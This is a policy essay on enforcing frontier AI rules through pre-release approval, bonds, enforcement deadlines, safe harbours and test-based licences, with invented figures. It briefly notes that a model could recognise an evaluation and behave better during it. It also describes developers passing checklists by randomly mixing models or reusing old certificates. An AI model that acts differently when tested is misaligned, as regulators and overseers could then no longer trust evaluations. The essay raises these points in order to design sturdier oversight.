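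The American proposals for AI differ on whether the government could stop a model's release. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without complying with the federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Warner's July bill would guarantee the government access to a model, but King & Spalding note that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything the government found. In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A model would still go on sale if officials did not use that power, so developers could still hope that officials would back down.

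If firms must obtain approval, the political pressure comes earlier but does not go away. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the agency has set itself deadlines for decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after patient groups had campaigned for it, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

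Drug reviewers can also be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it exists. An AI regulator would hear many more complaints about delay, from a developer losing $6.7 million a day and from ministers worried about foreign rivals. It could resist this pressure better if the law specified which tests a model had to pass, because officials could then point to a failed test rather than defend a personal judgement.

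Requiring approval only before release leaves a large gap, because a model can do harm before it is released, as one did in the Hugging Face hack. To prevent such accidents, a law would have to require approval earlier, such as before a developer gives a model internet access during tests.

### Money deposited in advance

A regulator that wants to fine a company usually has to pursue it for the money. A company can avoid or postpone payment by going bankrupt or by appealing for years. Delay alone benefits the company unless unpaid fines accrue interest. If a developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $300 million fine paid after five years is equivalent to a $186 million fine paid today.

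A company can be required to post a bond, which is money it deposits before starting a risky activity and gets back only if it meets its obligations. A company that disputes the loss of its bond has to sue to recover the money, so it does not gain by dragging the case out. American mining companies must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they dig up.

Texas offers evidence that bonds can change an industry. In the early 2000s the state began requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond or show equivalent financial security. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that a number of small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and that the small producers that stayed had better environmental results. Many small producers had previously been able to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Large producers had little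 scope to do that, and the same is true of the richest AI developers, so the Texas result is more relevant to AI start-ups than to the industry's leaders.

For a large developer, the bond would mainly speed up payment. Depositing $300 million for three months at 6% interest would cost the developer $4.5 million, which is little for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The same deposit could keep a start-up out of the market, so the amount should depend on revenue.

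A bond does not help if the official who would hesitate to impose a fine must also declare the bond forfeit. The law could instead have a bank hold the deposit and return it only when an independent evaluator certifies the test. Then, as with approval, the developer would lose if officials did nothing.

### Deadlines and published reasons

Officials can more easily let a firm off quietly if nobody outside the agency knows what they were supposed to do. California's water regulators publish their method for calculating penalties. Staff start with an amount based on the severity of the violation, then adjust it for factors such as intent, past violations, ability to pay and the profit from violating. Before imposing a penalty, the regulators publish the complaint and give the public 30 days to comment.

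The method leaves officials plenty of freedom. Board members changed the amount staff had calculated in 24% of penalty actions from 2009 to 2015, sometimes after negotiating with the violator. But Kang and Silveira found that most of the differences in punishment for similar violations reflected differences in plants' compliance costs. If every plant had faced a regulator with the same preferences, the spread in how strictly the state treated them would have shrunk by only 11%. The result covers 2000 to 2014 and does not isolate the effect of publishing the method, but it shows that regulators can publish guidance and keep penalties flexible without favouritism causing most of the variation in punishment.

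An enforcement policy for frontier AI could commit the regulator to opening a case within 30 days of learning about a missing test, deciding it within six months, and publishing its reasons if it imposes no penalty. Developers could then tell whether a rival avoided a penalty because it was innocent, the evidence was weak, or officials backed down.

In the United States, a legislature would have to write these duties into law. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless the statute gives them a standard to apply. The Supreme Court reasoned that agencies are better placed than courts to decide how to use their limited staff. That is a good argument against letting judges manage an agency's caseload, but an agency required to publish its reasons would still choose its own cases.

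If a regulator publishes how it responds to violations, companies may freely commit the ones it treats as minor. A published decision to close a case can also embarrass an innocent firm or reveal a weakness in its security. The regulator can publish its responses to violations while keeping its inspection plans secret, and it can leave out names and technical details when it clears a company.

Deadlines can also produce hurried decisions, as the drug approvals may show. A regulator that needs more time should be able to extend its deadline once by publishing an explanation. If it still does nothing, another enforcer could have the right to take over the case.

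### Rules that a limited test can enforce

No procedure will help if the regulator cannot tell who broke the rule. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator can enforce when it sees only a model's answers to a limited number of questions. They look for an arrangement in which companies with compliant models want to enter the market and those with non-compliant models choose to stay out.

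In their main version, a company pays an entry fee and receives a licence that lets it earn more when its test results are better. The licence must be designed so that a company with a non-compliant model does not expect to earn back the fee, while a company with a compliant model expects to earn more than the fee.

In an invented example, a model breaks the rule if it helps with 10% or more of dangerous requests. The regulator tries 50 random requests, and the developer may sell the model only if it refuses all of them. The developer pays a $10 million fee for each attempt at the test, and the licence caps its profit at $1.9 billion.

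| Share of dangerous requests the model helps with | Chance of passing | Expected profit before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | $1.15 billion |
| 9% | 0.9% | $17 million |
| 10% | 0.5% | $9.8 million |

The developer of the model in the last row loses money by applying, so it stays out even though the model might pass by luck. The model in the middle row is slightly better than the rule requires, and applying is still worthwhile on average even though the model will almost certainly fail. The regulator does not have to prove in court that anyone cheated.

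Some rules cannot work this way, however well the licence is designed. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable arrangement exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that any random mixture of two non-compliant results is also non-compliant.

Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests. A developer has two models that both break the rule.

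| | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 100% |
| Random mixture of A and B | 80% | 80% |

The developer sends each request to A or B at random, and so passes both parts of the checklist without improving either model. If the regulator rejected every result such a mixture can produce, it would also reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 80% of both kinds of request.

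A rule about the average of the two scores would satisfy the condition, because mixing two models that each have a low average cannot produce a high average. But a model could then make up for poor biology safeguards with excellent hacking safeguards, which legislators are unlikely to want. The regulator might do better to inspect how the service chooses between models as well as the answers it gives, as the EU's AI Office can when it has access to source code. Firms could then no longer pass by mixing models.

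The theory also assumes that the test shows how the model will behave in use. The licence would fail if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it, or if the developer knew the 50 requests in advance. Singh and colleagues ran experiments on fairness and on models' reliance on misleading features of the data, both of which are easier to measure than help with a biological weapon.

Legislators can apply the main lesson without the mathematics by asking what evidence would prove a violation. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. This sensibly includes models that someone could make dangerous later, but no limited test can rule out every possible modification. If the bill instead required developers to attempt five named modifications and file the results, it would cover less,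 but officials could check whether developers had complied.

### Protection for firms that comply

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a firm which takes certain steps will count as compliant or face a smaller penalty. For a threat of penalties to work, developers need assurance that taking those steps will protect them, and a safe harbour provides it, for instance when a properly run test has missed a danger.

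The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a version of this since the 1990s. If a company finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine but can still take away any profit from the violation. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that plants that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Plants that choose to report may already be more careful, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

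A safe harbour can become a loophole if the listed steps go out of date. A developer could run last year's test, miss a newly discovered danger and still be protected from punishment. When the regulator publishes a better test, protection for using the old one should end once developers have had enough notice to switch. Protection should never cover a developer that knew about the danger.

Regular revision also lets lawmakers change a rule without appearing to retreat. If the law requires experts to review a computing-power threshold every January using published criteria, firms learn little about the regulator's resolve from an increase in January, but much more from one in June that follows a campaign by developers. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill provides for yearly updates to its plan for federal oversight.

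That bill would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider an outdated rule, but it lets opponents end the rule by blocking a vote. Firms would have less reason to invest in compliance as the date approached. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by scheduling a review and leaving the old rule in force until they agree on a new one.

### A combined design for one test

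The designs work better together than separately. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in turnover, had a duty to complete a dangerous-capability test before release but could earn $200 million by launching a month early. Under the original assumptions, it had a 22% chance of paying a $150 million fine, a quarter of the EU maximum. The expected penalty was $34 million, so it launched early.

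Suppose a new law requires the developer to file a certificate from an independent evaluator before release. Anyone can see whether the certificate exists, so the chance of detection rises from 80% to 98%. The law also specifies the models and test it covers, so the chance that it applies rises from 70% to 95%. If the regulator must also open a case within 30 days and publish reasons for any waiver, the chance that it acts rises from 50% to 90%.

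Finally, the law replaces the discretionary fine with a charge of $10 million for each day on the market without a certificate, or $300 million for the month. Because the calculation is simple, the chance that a court upholds the penalty rises from 80% to 90%. All these figures are invented.

| Design | Chance of paying | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 22% | $150 million | $34 million |
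| With a certificate and a precise duty | 37% | $150 million | $56 million |
| With a deadline and published reasons as well | 67% | $150 million | $101 million |
| With a fixed daily charge as well | 75% | $300 million | $226 million |

A developer that complies may still be charged by mistake. If this happens 2% of the time, the expected penalty for complying is $6 million, so launching early raises the expected penalty by $220 million. The developer waits because this increase is more than the $200 million gain from launching early.

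The calculation assumes immediate payment. If the developer could postpone a penalty for five years without interest, the added expected penalty would have a present value to the developer of only about $137 million, so it would launch. The law therefore also needs to require the developer to deposit a $300 million bond before release.

Even with the bond, the margin is narrow, because the developer waits only if it puts the chance that the regulator acts above 82%. A rule barring businesses from using a model without a certificate could lower that threshold by reducing the gain from an early launch. Launching early might then bring $80 million instead of $200 million, and the developer would wait as long as it put the chance above 34%.

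The regulator would more closely supervise a developer that launched without a certificate. For the next two years, the developer might need the regulator's approval for each release, which could cost it more than the charge. A developer with a clean record would need only the evaluator's certificate.

### Mistakes, concealment and lost products

Rigid rules will sometimes delay a release that would make people safer. Suppose criminals discover how to make a widely used model write harmful software, and the developer prepares a correction. If the law treats the corrected model as a new one, the dangerous version could stay in use for six weeks while the evaluator tests its replacement. The law could exempt changes that only add safeguards and allow emergency releases for a limited time, provided the developer completes the test afterwards.

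Strict penalties also give companies a reason to hide violations. Suppose a developer that reports an incident always pays $50 million, while a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. Reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for a hidden incident exceeds $250 million. If the law cuts the fine for promptly reported incidents to $10 million, the penalty for hidden ones only has to exceed $50 million. The lower fine also weakens deterrence of the original violation, so the reduction should be largest for incidents that a careful developer could not have prevented.

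A developer could also use the certificate to conceal improvements in a model's abilities, by having an early version tested and then releasing a more capable version under the old certificate. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to record exactly which version it tested, and the regulator would need to compare that version with the one on sale.

Some companies may respond by keeping products out of a strict jurisdiction. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several features in the EU, including its AI system Apple Intelligence, because of the Digital Markets Act. The next month Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Such announcements are also a form of lobbying. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in 2025, but users had to wait, and some may have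 gone without a useful product for reasons unrelated to safety.

A rule that applies to every model sold in the EU or California would still apply to a developer that moved its headquarters elsewhere. To escape the rule, the developer would have to stop selling there. If a quarter of its $20 billion turnover comes from the EU, leaving that market for a year would lose it $5 billion in revenue, far more than it would lose from a one-month delay for a test. A threat to leave is more believable when it involves a single product with few European customers, or when it comes from a small company that cannot afford the bond.

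The rule is meant to make firms withhold models that fail its test. If nobody can tell what the law requires, firms may also withhold safe models, which has no benefit. A precise test with a published deadline makes this less likely.
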